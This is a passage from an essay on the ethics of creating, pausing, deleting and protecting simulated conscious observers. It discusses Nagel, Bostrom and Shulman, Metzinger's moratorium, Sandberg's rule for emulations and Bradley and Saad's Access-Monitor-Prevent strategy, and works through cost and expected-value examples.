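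Parents' duties also have limits. A couple who can't cope may give their child to someone who can, and makers could presumably do the same with a world they can no longer afford to run. Simulated animals might have a weaker claim on their makers. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) that the creators of artificial life may have obligations like a parent's to a child or an owner's to a pet. Many people would accept that an owner who has tried and failed to find a sick dog a home may have it put down, but hardly anyone would accept that about a child.

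### Four ways to stop

If the makers switch off the machine, the observers will feel nothing. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explained in a 1970 essay how that could still be bad for them. On his view, death is bad for the person who dies because it deprives her of the good things she would have had if she had gone on living. The loss can be written as

loss = value of the life she would otherwise have had − value of the life she gets

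counting only from the moment of the decision. Epicurus objected more than two thousand years ago that death can't harm anyone, because by the time it comes there is nobody left to harm. But his argument also implies that it isn't bad for a sleeping child if someone kills her without waking her, which few people can believe.

Suppose the simulated woman is 40 and would have had 40 more good years. The table shows what she loses in four cases, though she notices nothing in any of them.

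| What the makers do | What she loses |
|---|---|
| Delete the only record of her | 40 years |
| Save her whole world, pause it, and resume it a century later | Nothing |
| Save her whole world, pause it, and never resume it | 40 years |
| Delete one of several copies of her | Between almost nothing and 40 years |

A long pause is less of a problem if everyone in the simulation stops at the same time. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. A coma patient may wake to find that her children have grown up, but observers who are all paused together miss nothing. Makers who need to save money should therefore pause the whole population, not one person at a time.

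A temporary pause and a permanent one look the same on the day they begin. A pause can become permanent if nobody restarts the simulation, whereas deleting a population requires someone to give a command. If the archive storing a paused population has a 2% chance each year of being lost to a fire, a bankruptcy or an unreadable file format, it has about an even chance of lasting 35 years.

The woman's loss should be measured against the life that the makers could reasonably have given her. If it were measured against what they had planned for her, they could make the loss seem smaller by planning to delete her soon anyway. Had they scheduled her deletion for Friday, she would seem to lose only four days by being deleted on Monday. By the same reasoning, a kidnapper could say that he took very little from his hostage by killing her, since he was going to shoot her later anyway.

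The loss is hardest to judge when there are copies. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine one being that splits into five, each with all the original's memories. Someone kills one of them ten minutes later, which seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. The other four will carry on with almost everything the dead one cared about. If the split happened 20 years ago, the dead one may have had a marriage and children that the others never had, and her death is much more like anyone else's. (Whether exact copies count separately, which an earlier section discussed, matters most before they diverge.)

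A digital mind can also lose more by dying if, like the minds discussed earlier, it could live for centuries. Schwitzgebel and Garza give the example of an 80-year-old woman who has ten years left to live and her artificial twin, who has a thousand.

### What makers owe a saved state

An observer feels nothing while her simulation is paused and saved. She is more like a patient whom doctors have put into a coma than like a frozen embryo, because she had plans before the pause, such as meeting her sister on Thursday, and an embryo has never had any. Many people think that nobody has a duty to bring every frozen embryo to birth, but the makers should wake the saved observer if they can do so at a reasonable cost, as doctors should with their patient.

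The duty to continue a saved world can't apply to every saved state. If the makers of an inhabited world saved it every night for ten years, they would have about 3,650 copies of the population, and they don't owe each copy a future. The people in Monday's backup lost nothing, because the run continued and they lived through Tuesday. The last state saved before the run stops is different, because nobody is continuing those lives.

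Bostrom and Shulman propose that developers of today's most advanced AI systems permanently store the full state of each running system when they end it, so that people in the future could revive it and give it a better existence. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on this may be reasonable. If the full state is too large to store, developers could keep the trained model, the random seeds and every input, so that someone could later recompute the final state exactly.

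Saving only the starting conditions has a serious drawback if the system is conscious. To recover a 40-year-old woman from them, a computer would have to run her life again from the beginning. If two runs contain twice as much experience as one, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, she would go through every illness and bereavement a second time just so that the makers could use less storage.

Storage can also be dangerous for the people in it, because the archive might fall into the hands of someone cruel. Let p be the chance that decent people revive the woman and G the value of the life they would give her. Let q be the chance that cruel people revive her and B how bad that life would be. Keeping her is better for her than deleting her if

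pG > qB

If the bad life would be as bad as the good one is good, storage is worth it whenever she is more likely to meet decent people than cruel ones. If the bad life would be a hundred times worse, even a small risk of theft could make deletion kinder. Makers who store people therefore need good security and someone they trust to hold the keys.

Reviving someone costs more than storing her because running a mind uses electricity, but makers can choose how fast to run it. At a tenth of the speed, a year of the woman's life takes ten calendar years, and the bill for each calendar year is roughly a tenth as large. The total is about the same but easier to pay from a small, steady income. It therefore makes sense to measure what the makers owe in years of her life rather than calendar years. Parents don't owe their children immortality, so makers who have given someone a full human lifespan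 have a much better claim to have met their obligation than makers who stop after six years.

### Undoing a catastrophe

Suppose an earthquake kills 10,000 people in a simulated city of a million. The makers didn't plan it, but they could restore a backup from the night before and prevent it.

If they do this the next day, it is close to a rescue. The dead get their lives back, and everyone else loses a day of memories, a loss people can survive after a bad concussion. It doesn't cancel the pain of those who lay under the rubble, because the computation that produced it has already happened, as an earlier section explained. It also removes the only people the makers could have compensated for that pain.

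If the makers wait ten years, restoring the backup is much worse than leaving things alone. By then the survivors have remarried, changed jobs and made new friends. At the birth rate in the earlier population example, about 110,000 children have been born since the earthquake. Restoring the backup would bring back 10,000 people, but it would end those children's lives and replace every survivor with someone who remembers none of the last ten years.

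The makers could use an old backup in kinder ways than rewinding the whole world. They could copy just the 10,000 victims from it and put them into the present city. The victims would wake up ten years late, like coma patients, but nobody else would lose anything. Or the makers could start a second world from the backup and keep both running. The first option would be hard to hide, since people would notice if their dead neighbours came home. Makers who choose to rewind instead may be doing it mainly to keep their existence secret.

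Editing a mind raises a related problem, since a small edit might cure someone's depression but a large one could make her content with anything. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, especially worry that people will be tempted to build minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. Makers who had run out of money could produce the same result by editing a whole population to look forward to being switched off. On Nagel's account, this would hardly reduce the harm, because the people would still lose their future even if they no longer objected.

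Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a digital mind could judge edits to it. The makers would save a copy of an observer, edit the original, let the edited version live for a while, and then wake the saved copy to approve or veto the change. This keeps the edit from influencing its own approval. But the saved copy would have to learn that it lives in a simulation, and afterwards there would be two observers who don't want to be deleted. The method best suits small changes that the makers test briefly, before the two versions have grown far apart.

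### Watching an atrocity

The makers see an army approaching a village. They know from the officers' conversations that the soldiers will kill everyone in it, and they have funding to study how massacres happen.

Researchers have watched people die for the sake of data before. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn what the disease did untreated. It kept penicillin from them even after the drug came into wide use. The researchers hadn't infected the men, and they did collect data, but almost nobody now thinks either fact excuses the study.

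The makers would have even less of an excuse. They created the conditions that led to the massacre, they can stop it at no risk to themselves, and nobody else can. They are also more than ordinary bystanders, because the massacre can happen only if their computer works out every shot. A real massacre still happens if a journalist puts down her camera and walks away. Unlike any rescuer in the real world, the makers could pause everything the night before and take a year to decide what to do, and no one would suffer in the meantime.

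An intervention might cause something worse, such as a longer war, but so might any rescue, and we don't usually let people drown because they might go on to cause an accident. A better objection to intervening is that people whose makers fixed everything could never run their own affairs or learn from their mistakes. Good parents let their children fail at things too. That is a reason to let the inhabitants lose elections, quarrel and go bankrupt, but not to let an army wipe out a village.

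Makers should decide in advance when they will intervene in a simulation, and the person whose research depends on the outcome shouldn't make the decision. Many drug trials have an independent board that can stop them early if the drug is harming patients. A simulation could have a similar board, and a program that pauses the run when it detects events on an agreed list, such as a mass killing or a famine. The board could then choose the mildest change that works. If soldiers had been ordered to shoot the people of a village, flooding the road there would be better than rewriting the soldiers' minds. The researchers would still have a complete record of everything that led up to the order.

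### Whether to tell them

In Lem's story, a colleague suggests that Dobb could tell the personoids he exists. Dobb refuses because of his own feelings rather than theirs. Telling them would look as if he wanted a response, and he would find any response painfully embarrassing.

Observers have strong reasons to want to know that they have makers. Someone who doesn't know this can't ask her makers for help, refuse an edit or object to being switched off. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. A research subject who doesn't know about the research can't give informed consent. People also build their lives on beliefs about where they came from, so a nun who has prayed every day for 50 years might want to know that researchers made her world.

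But telling observers that they live in a simulation could terrify them or convince them that nothing they do matters. It might also make them dependent on the makers' approval. The makers couldn't undo the disclosure without editing the memories of everyone who knew. Disclosure would also ruin the experiment if it required people to behave as if nobody were watching.

Makers would have a serious reason to stay silent if disclosure would harm the observers, but only a weak one if it would harm the experiment. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers when a study wouldn't work otherwise, but the volunteers have agreed to take part, the deception usually lasts an hour or so, and the researchers explain it afterwards. Simulated observers would never have volunteered, and they would be deceived for their whole lives. It would be even worse if the makers planted false evidence to mislead physicists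 who were getting close to the truth.

The makers could have a pollster inside the simulation ask people whether they would want to know whether their world had makers, without revealing that it does. If most people said yes, and still said yes after thinking about the possible answers, the makers could no longer claim to be keeping quiet for the observers' sake.

### A grant that ends in year six

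Suppose a research group has a grant to run a world of a million people for ten years. Each person costs $10 a month to run, the same as the robot, so the world costs $120 million a year and the full grant is $1.2 billion. At the end of year six, the funder withdraws. The inhabitants are adults who could expect 40 more good years on average, and time passes at the same rate inside the world as outside.

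The example's price is optimistic because it assumes hardware nearly 30 times as efficient as the Frontier supercomputer, which draws roughly 20 megawatts. If a brain needs only as much computing as the lowest estimate, and electricity is ten cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one mind on Frontier would cost about $3,400 a year.

| Option | Further cost | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everyone now | None | 40 million |
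| Finish the ten years, then delete everyone | $480 million over 4 years | 36 million |
| Run everyone at a tenth of the speed for 40 years, then delete them | $480 million over 40 years | 36 million |
| Support 100,000 people for life and delete the rest | $480 million over 40 years | 36 million |
| Save and pause everyone | Storage | None if someone resumes the run for good, 40 million if nobody does |
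| Support everyone for life | $4.8 billion over 40 years | None |

Three of the options cost the same and save the same number of years, but they distribute them very differently. Choosing 100,000 people by lottery would split up families and friends, while finishing the run would give everyone four more years. Most people would probably think finishing the run is fairer, though lottery winners would get 40 years instead of four.

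The table also shows that most of the loss came from the original plan. If the funder had kept its promise, the makers would still have deleted everyone at the end of year ten, a loss of 36 million years. The withdrawal adds only four million. A committee that approved the ten-year plan because every inhabitant would have a good decade was relying on Ana and Vijay's argument.

The makers should begin by saving everyone's state and pausing the run. The inhabitants lose nothing by being paused, nobody has to live through a last day, and the makers can take as long as they like to look for money. If there is a 25% chance that someone will eventually resume the run and let people live out their lives, pausing preserves ten million years of life on average, compared with four million for finishing the run. If the chance is below 10%, finishing the run would preserve more.

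Makers would need a much larger storage budget than Bostrom and Shulman suggest. A budget of 0.1% of the grant is $1.2 million, or $1.20 per person. By the earlier estimate, each person's synapses fill a petabyte, so that budget is enough only if a terabyte costs about a tenth of a cent. Magnetic tape now costs thousands of times more. Recomputing everyone from the starting conditions would avoid the expense, but it would put a million people through the same six years again.

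The funder isn't free to simply stop paying either. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm a society's AIs share responsibility for the harm. A funder that knows its money keeps a million people alive should at least pay for the archive before it withdraws.

Children would make all of this harder. If the inhabitants had them at the rate of the example city, 11,000 people would be born every year, and there would never be a time when everyone had lived a full life. The makers would have to keep paying forever, find someone else who would, or make the population infertile, which would cause a great deal of grief.

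The makers could have avoided most of these choices by starting with fewer people. The $720 million they spent in six years would have supported about 130,000 people for 46 years each.

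## How to act without knowing whether anyone is there

The funder in the last example might also refuse to pay because it doubts the million people feel anything. Nobody can prove the funder wrong, and it will have to decide whether to pay for the electricity long before experts agree on what consciousness requires. Makers need a way of deciding in the meantime.

### A 1% chance of a hundred billion people

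The simplest approach is to multiply. If *p* is the probability that the people in a simulation are conscious and *N* is how many of them there are, the expected number of conscious people is

E = p × N

A rerun of human history would contain about 10¹¹ lives. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that those people are conscious should give the simulation as much weight as one that certainly contains 10⁹ conscious people. More than 40 billion of the lives would end in childhood, and at 1% those deaths would count as much as 400 million deaths of children who are certainly conscious. That is about 80 years of real deaths among children under five, at the current rate of nearly five million a year.

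The same multiplication makes it easier to justify a useful simulation. By an earlier calculation, a treatment that reduced people's suffering by 1% would have to reach 10 trillion people to make up for one rerun of history. If there is only a 1% chance that the simulated people can suffer, the treatment would have to reach 100 billion.

The "expected" figure of a billion conscious people is a little misleading, because if the simulated people all have the same kind of brain and run on the same kind of computer, either all hundred billion are conscious or none are. A drug that harms one patient in a hundred will almost certainly harm somebody if enough people take it, but if simulated brains can't feel anything, the simulation harms none of the simulated people, however many there are. Running a thousand simulations doesn't spread the risk either, because the makers will be right every time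 or wrong every time. Anyone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes should therefore be more cautious than the expected figure alone would justify.

The 1% is only an illustration, and it is probably low for a detailed copy of a human brain, given the survey answers described earlier.

### Tiny chances of enormous numbers

Suppose someone claims that each of the four trillion particles in Frontier-E, a large cosmological simulation, has experiences. Hardly anyone believes this, but it is difficult to be certain that it's false. A cosmologist who gives it one chance in a billion has to count 4,000 expected observers. If that doesn't worry her, someone else can claim that every particle contains 10²⁰ minds. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

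A cosmologist can ignore the possibility that simulated particles suffer, because they might just as easily enjoy the simulation, and without evidence either way the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to simulated plague victims. If they feel anything, they probably feel something bad, because their brains are organised like the brains of people in pain.

Another reply is that a claim becomes less credible as the number in it grows. If the probability of a claim about *N* minds is *c*/*N*, where *c* is a constant, the expected number of minds is *c*, however large *N* is. This reasoning is sensible for a stranger who keeps raising the number, but not for a rerun of history, where nobody disputes that the program models 10¹¹ brains. The doubt there is about whether a modelled brain feels anything, and modelling more brains doesn't increase that doubt.

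A third reply is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. More recently, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long used 1 in 1,000 as the threshold at which the chance that an AI is conscious starts to matter. Makers could not ignore a 1% chance under either threshold.

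Thresholds also let makers divide a large risk into small ones. A company might run 1,000 kinds of simulation, each with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of containing conscious people. Each is below Buffon's threshold, but the chance that at least one contains conscious people is about 1%. The company should therefore apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything it runs. Even then, Saad thinks some catastrophes would be bad enough to guard against at low probabilities.

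The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids the multiplication in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He first asks whether there is evidence of a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, one that would be irresponsible to ignore. If there is, he argues, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, doing enough to deal with it but no more than is reasonably necessary. He proposes that panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, judge what is proportionate.

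Frontier-E's particles fail Birch's first test, because nothing about them resembles what scientists associate with feeling. A detailed copy of a mouse's brain would probably pass. Birch's approach seems the most practical of the replies, since it requires evidence about the particular system, and imagining a larger number of observers doesn't provide that evidence. People will still disagree about which possibilities are realistic. A panel with no simulated members may also be too willing to accept risks to simulated beings.

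### The cost of protecting nobody

Precautions can also be a mistake. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) warn that protecting systems that feel nothing could waste money and political energy, delay useful technology and, at worst, lead people to neglect human welfare.

The world of a million people shows how large the waste could be. Supporting them all for life would cost $4.8 billion and provide 40 million years of life, at $120 a year. If there is only a 1% chance that they are conscious, each expected year of conscious life would cost $12,000. That is less than the £20,000 to £30,000 that Britain's health service has long been willing to pay for an extra year in good health. But the best malaria charities save a child's life for roughly $5,000, or about $100 a year if the child lives another 50 years, so the same money would do more than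 100 times as much good there.

Makers may owe more to people they created than to strangers, so the comparison doesn't excuse them for abandoning a world they have already started, but it is a good reason not to start one. If the chance that the world contains anyone conscious is 1 in 10,000, each expected year would cost $1.2 million, and it's hard to believe that anyone should pay that while children are dying of malaria.

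Canceling a simulation also means losing what people could have learned from it. Suppose a simulated epidemic would have shown which quarantine rules work, but its makers cancel it to spare simulated people who would not have been conscious. Some real patients may then die in the next epidemic, and nobody will be able to identify them, just as nobody could have identified the simulated victims if the makers had gone ahead.

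If K is the value of what the makers would learn and S is the harm they would cause if the inhabitants are conscious, then by the standard of expected value they should run the simulation only if

K > p × S

People who run a simulation may be unable to find out much about the probability that it contains conscious observers, but they can often reduce the suffering it would contain if it did. Removing 99% of that suffering reduces the expected suffering as much as lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01%, and it doesn't require anyone to solve the problem of consciousness.

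### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He intends more exact rules to gradually replace the ban as the evidence improves.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes an earlier version of Metzinger's argument. In it, researchers ask for money to engineer infants with mental disabilities so that they can study how the infants develop. No decent ethics committee would approve the project. Metzinger thinks the first conscious machines could be like those infants. They would have all kinds of defects and experience them, and nobody would represent them on any committee.

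In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who used to simulate neural networks, warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations. He says the makers would have a duty to look after these emulations.

Like Basl's presumption, the moratorium would affect attempts to evolve intelligent life in a simulation but not today's cosmological simulations. Because of the word "knowingly", it would not cover conscious simulations that people run unwittingly. In 2023, Saad estimated that if technological progress continues, there is a 60% chance that large conscious simulations become feasible and, if they do, a 40% chance that people unwittingly run them on a large scale. Together, these estimates imply a 24% chance that both happen.

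Saad also gives a 60% chance that people will deliberately run such simulations in large numbers once they are feasible. Deliberate and unwitting simulations could both exist, because some makers might know what they were doing while others didn't. Combined with his 25% chance that nobody runs them on a large scale, his figures imply an overall chance of 15% that both kinds will exist and 9% that only the unwitting kind will. He gives only about a 5% chance that humans would universally enforce a ban. All these numbers are one philosopher's judgement, and others could reasonably choose very different ones.

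Butlin and Lappas give an example of how a feature linked to consciousness can appear by accident. The designers of Perceiver, a type of neural network, unintentionally gave it some elements of a global workspace, a system for sharing information among specialised parts of a mind. One leading theory holds that this sharing produces consciousness. Butlin and Lappas don't think any existing AI system is likely to be conscious, but they expect that developers could eventually create a conscious one just by pursuing better performance.

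Butlin and Lappas therefore oppose the moratorium. Research on consciousness could show developers how to build useful systems that lack it, or which conditions make a particular kind of system suffer. It could also help careless or cruel people build conscious systems, but they think the benefits are worth that risk. Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a company that works on machine consciousness, so he has an interest in letting the research continue, but the point about accidents is still a good one.

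In the same Live Science article, Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone will tell us whether software can suffer, and says, "We have to build these systems." He suggests building a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious and in pain. But an accurate copy of a human brain would say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything, so the experiment could create a victim without answering the question.

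*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's prediction of an explosion of human-like suffering rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. To defeat his proposed moratorium, this objection would have to show that machines can't suffer. If it shows only that we have no good reason to think they can, Metzinger can reply that the risk is enough to justify a moratorium. In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he says that people who want to minimise suffering should always err on the side of caution.

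"Always" is too strong if caution also harms someone. The moratorium is easiest to defend for a project such as a rerun of history, whose inhabitants would certainly suffer if they were conscious. It is harder to defend for a small experiment that might teach us how to avoid creating beings that suffer.

### A fruit fly and a mouse

Sandberg began to worry about simulated minds one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided it was simpler than the chemical networks inside the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

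His rule for emulated animals, as BioEdge reports it, is to assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. People can follow this rule without deciding whether the emulation is conscious, but they need some idea of what the original animal feels.

The rule requires little for an emulated fruit fly, because people do very little for real flies. Laboratories kill them by the thousand. There is some evidence that flies have something like pain. Khuong and colleagues reported in 2019 that flies with a damaged leg nerve remained unusually sensitive to heat after the injury had healed. A cautious laboratory could follow the rule with almost no effort by stimulating an emulated fly's damage-sensing neurons only when it has a good reason.

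Researchers also need to check that the system really is an emulation. After the company Eon produced a virtual fly with a body, a participant in the forum thread *Trym Braathen's quick takes* reasoned that a full copy of a fly's brain should feel pleasure and pain. But the company's explanation suggested that the virtual fly's brain wasn't a full copy. Sandberg's rule is much less helpful for a partial copy, because nobody knows which mental properties the missing parts supported.

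The rule requires more care with a mouse. Sandberg says that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he also suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may be too painful for its emulation.

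Removing pain may change the animal too much. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) questions whether anything could guide behaviour as pain does without causing suffering. A simulated mouse that didn't mind being hurt would be a poor model of a real one, at least for research on fear or injury.

Using emulated mice in experiments could still spare real ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an emulated mouse suffers as a real one would. Replacing one real mouse with one emulated mouse then removes 90% of the expected suffering. But emulations would be easy to copy, and a laboratory that ran more than ten emulated experiments in place of each real one would increase expected suffering. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has pointed out that scientists will probably have to experiment on real animals to make the emulations accurate.

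The rule is easiest to apply to a human emulation. Sandberg says that even if we doubt that emulated people feel anything or deserve rights, it is better to assume they do. The rule doesn't directly apply to creatures that evolved inside a simulation, because they are not copies of anything. Following it also repeats any mistakes in how people treat the originals, so if we are wrong to do so little for real flies, we will be wrong about emulated ones too.

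### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, who argued that an AI might matter even without experiences, have also proposed a way to prevent suffering in digital minds. They would let makers create a system with a serious chance of being conscious only if the makers could know what it was experiencing. Their strategy has three steps:

1. Access. Before building the system, the makers establish that it could be turned into a normally functioning human through a series of small replacements. Each replacement may change at most a tenth of the system, and its detailed functional organisation must stay the same throughout. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, but the laws of nature must allow them.
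2. Monitor. While the system runs, the makers track its functional states and work out what it is experiencing from what humans experience in the matching states.
3. Prevent. The makers keep the system out of every state that goes with suffering in humans. They can shield it from harmful events or change how it processes them.

The first step relies on the dancing qualia argument, in which a patient's experience of an apple switches between red and blue without her noticing. Bradley and Saad conclude that if the system is conscious, its experiences can't be very different from a human's. This conditional conclusion is enough here, because an unconscious system can't suffer.

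They don't need to claim that all systems with a brain's organisation have the same experiences. An antimatter copy of you might have exactly your organisation, but no surgeon could exchange its parts for yours one at a time, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the copy would feel pain where you feel pleasure, so the strategy would forbid anyone to create it.

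The whole strategy fails if the dancing qualia argument fails. Schwitzgebel objected that introspection could miss the switch. In that case, a system could be in pain while its makers inferred from its states that it was comfortable. Integrated information theory also conflicts with the argument, though Bradley and Saad reject that theory for other reasons.

The first step would be hard to carry out even if the argument is sound. Makers would have to establish the connection from theory, because testing it by building the series of intermediate systems would create the minds they needed permission to create.

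AI systems produced by machine learning would almost certainly fail the test, because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. An emulation has the best chance of passing, since its makers aim to copy a brain's organisation. Bradley and Saad therefore think we have a moral reason to prioritise whole brain emulation over other ways of creating digital minds. But the flawed early emulations that Sandberg expects would fail too, because a badly scanned brain wouldn't match a normally functioning human. Bradley and Saad also leave animals for future research, so for now an emulated person could pass the test but an emulated mouse couldn't.

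The strategy also forbids makers from removing an emulation's capacity for pain, because the result would no longer match a normal human. Bradley and Saad consider relaxing this rule. Makers might be able to give an emulation something like pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. They would have to be careful, because people born unable to feel bodily pain tend to be injured often and die young.

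Bradley and Saad also consider using each approved system as the starting point for a slightly better one. If each version had 1% more memory than the last, memory would double after 70 rounds. But with each round, the makers would know a little less about what it was like to be the resulting system.

For a simulated history, the third step is decisive. Plagues, sieges and bereavements put people into states associated with suffering, so the makers could simulate a pleasant afternoon in 1340 but not the Black Death that followed. Bradley and Saad discuss allowing some suffering if the sufferers have worthwhile lives and benefit from it. A child who died of plague at two wouldn't meet that condition, and Bradley and Saad worry that allowing some suffering could gradually lead to allowing something terrible.

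### Keeping out of the middle

Suppose a firefighter in a burning data centre has time to save either a technician or a server that holds a million simulated people, who have a 1% chance of being conscious. Multiplying gives an expected 10,000 conscious people on the server, so she should leave the technician. He will have died to save equipment if the simulated people weren't conscious, but if she saves him and they were, a million people will have died.

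Schwitzgebel and Garza advise designers to avoid creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. If every AI either clearly mattered morally or clearly didn't, the firefighter would know what to do. They also advise designing each AI so that people's emotional reactions to it fit its real status. Otherwise, people might overlook a simulated person who appears only as a row in a spreadsheet, or pity a program that begs for its life but feels nothing.

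Almost every simulated observer would currently have an unclear status. This includes even a perfect emulation of a human brain, because some serious researchers think that consciousness requires life or the right kind of hardware. In practice, the advice not to create observers of unclear status amounts to a moratorium until the theories of consciousness converge, which may never happen.

Someone also has to decide which cases are unclear. If makers judged their own cases, the advice wouldn't stop Saad's unwitting makers, because they would feel sure that nobody was inside and call the case clear. The advice would work better if a project counted as unclear whenever a substantial share of independent experts thought its inhabitants might be conscious.

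### Rules that already apply

Laws on research protect living subjects. Bostrom notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses. That covers a real mouse but not an emulated one, which isn't a living vertebrate. Federal rules in the United States define a human research subject as a living individual, so a simulated person probably wouldn't qualify.

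Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Such laws would make it hard for a simulated person to go to court in their own name, though they don't forbid makers to treat simulated people well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends starting early to design institutions for the rights of digital beings, because AI could soon speed up technological change so much that governments would have little time to do it later.

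Voluntary rules are more developed. Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for organisations that do advanced AI research, including those that aren't trying to build anything conscious:

1. Give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI, or that explains the risks and benefits of consciousness in AI.
2. Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to that research, and only with effective ways to minimise suffering.
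3. Proceed gradually, with strict safety procedures and advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge, except where it would help irresponsible people create conscious systems that they might mistreat.
5. Don't make overconfident claims about consciousness, and admit what is uncertain.

They recommend weighing risks against expected benefits, so that greater benefits can justify greater risks. But they think it very unlikely that anyone could justify using probably conscious systems on a large scale. An organisation that finds it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause its work and not release the system. They also suggest borrowing the "three Rs" of animal research: replace the subjects with something that can't suffer, reduce their number, and refine the procedures to cause less harm. The makers of a simulated epidemic could replace most of the inhabitants with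 simple statistical rules, simulate one town instead of a country, and leave out the worst pain.

These principles bind only those who adopt them, although a funder could require them. A cosmology group that started adding observers to its simulations might never have heard of the principles.

At least one AI company has started taking precautions. In 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models, gave some of them the ability to end abusive conversations, and promised to keep the trained weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It said it was very uncertain whether the models had any moral status. These measures are proportionate because little is lost if the models feel nothing. Keeping the weights preserves each trained model but not the state of each running copy, so it falls short of the storage that Bostrom and Shulman proposed.

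### What each rule asks, from galaxies to people

The table shows how the rules apply to a cosmological simulation without observers and to accurate emulations of three brains. In these hypothetical cases, researchers want to run one of each, and each emulated brain would have a suitable virtual body and surroundings.

| Rule | Galaxies | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Go ahead, if one may ignore tiny chances | Avoid harm that is cheap to avoid | Run it if the benefit exceeds the expected suffering | The same, but with more at stake |
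| Proportionate precaution | Nothing | Cheap precautions, if sentience is a realistic possibility | Public limits on painful experiments | Strong protection, with a public decision on whether to start |
| Moratorium until 2050 | Nothing | Don't run it if it might be conscious | Don't run it | Don't run it |
| Same treatment as the original | Nothing | Treat it like a real fly | Give painkillers, and rule out anything too painful for a real mouse | Treat it as a person |
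| Access, Monitor, Prevent | Nothing | Don't build it if there is a serious chance that it is conscious | Don't build it unless someone extends the test to animals | Build it only if it passes the test, and prevent all suffering |
| Avoid unclear status | Nothing | Don't build it if its status is unclear | Don't build it while its status is unclear | Don't build it while its status is unclear |
| Research principles | Nothing | Assess it before moving on to larger brains | Run it only for research that helps protect such minds | The same, with outside experts and possibly its consent |

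The last column is about one emulated person living in comfort. A faithful rerun of human history would be much harder to permit. It would break the moratorium, put people through things that nobody may do to a person, and fill the simulation with the states that Bradley and Saad want to prevent. By expected value, makers could still run it if they expected to learn enough, so they would be strongly tempted to exaggerate what they might learn.

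## What simulated observers would show humans about their own origins

One strong reason to simulate people, even under rules like these, is to find out where we come from. By running a simulation with observers in it many times, its makers could learn how often planets produce life and intelligence. Building even one would also give them a reason to suspect that somebody had built their own world.

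### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. He thought anything like human intelligence would have only a tiny chance of reappearing. The philosopher Clément Vidal has proposed doing the same for the whole universe in software. Researchers would run many simulated universes, some with our physical constants and some with others, and count how many produced stars, life and intelligence.

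We can't infer how often intelligence arises from our own case, because anyone who asks must live somewhere it did. We would find ourselves here whether it arises on half of all suitable planets or on one in a trillion. The makers of a simulated universe would also see the planets where it never arose.

The makers would still need many runs. If intelligence appears in none of *n* runs, we can be 95% confident that it arises in fewer than about 3/*n* of them on average. A thousand simulated planets without intelligence would therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. If our galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, that rate allows for up to 30 million civilisations. To show that we are probably alone in the galaxy, the makers would need about 30 billion runs without intelligence.

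Successes would be more informative. If 300 planets out of a thousand produced intelligence, we would have to explain why we haven't met anyone. Turchin and colleagues suggest that aliens facing the same puzzle might simulate other possible civilisations to solve it, and that ours could be one of them.

A simulation's answer about how life began would be only as good as the chemistry in the program, and nobody knows how life began. Cosmologists adjust their rules for star formation until the simulated galaxies resemble real ones. But if the makers of a simulation adjusted a rule for the origin of life until life appeared, they would be assuming what they wanted to find out.

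No number of runs would recover our own particular past. The makers don't know its exact starting state, and small errors grow. If e₀ is the error at the start and *d* is the time it takes to double, the error after time *t* is

e = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

until it is as large as the thing they are trying to predict. Suppose that errors in a weather simulation double every two days. An error of one part in a million will swamp the forecast after 20 doublings, or 40 days. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely would gain only another 40 days. A simulation that began with superb data for 1 January 1588 would have lost track of the weather months before Atlantic storms wrecked much of the Spanish Armada.

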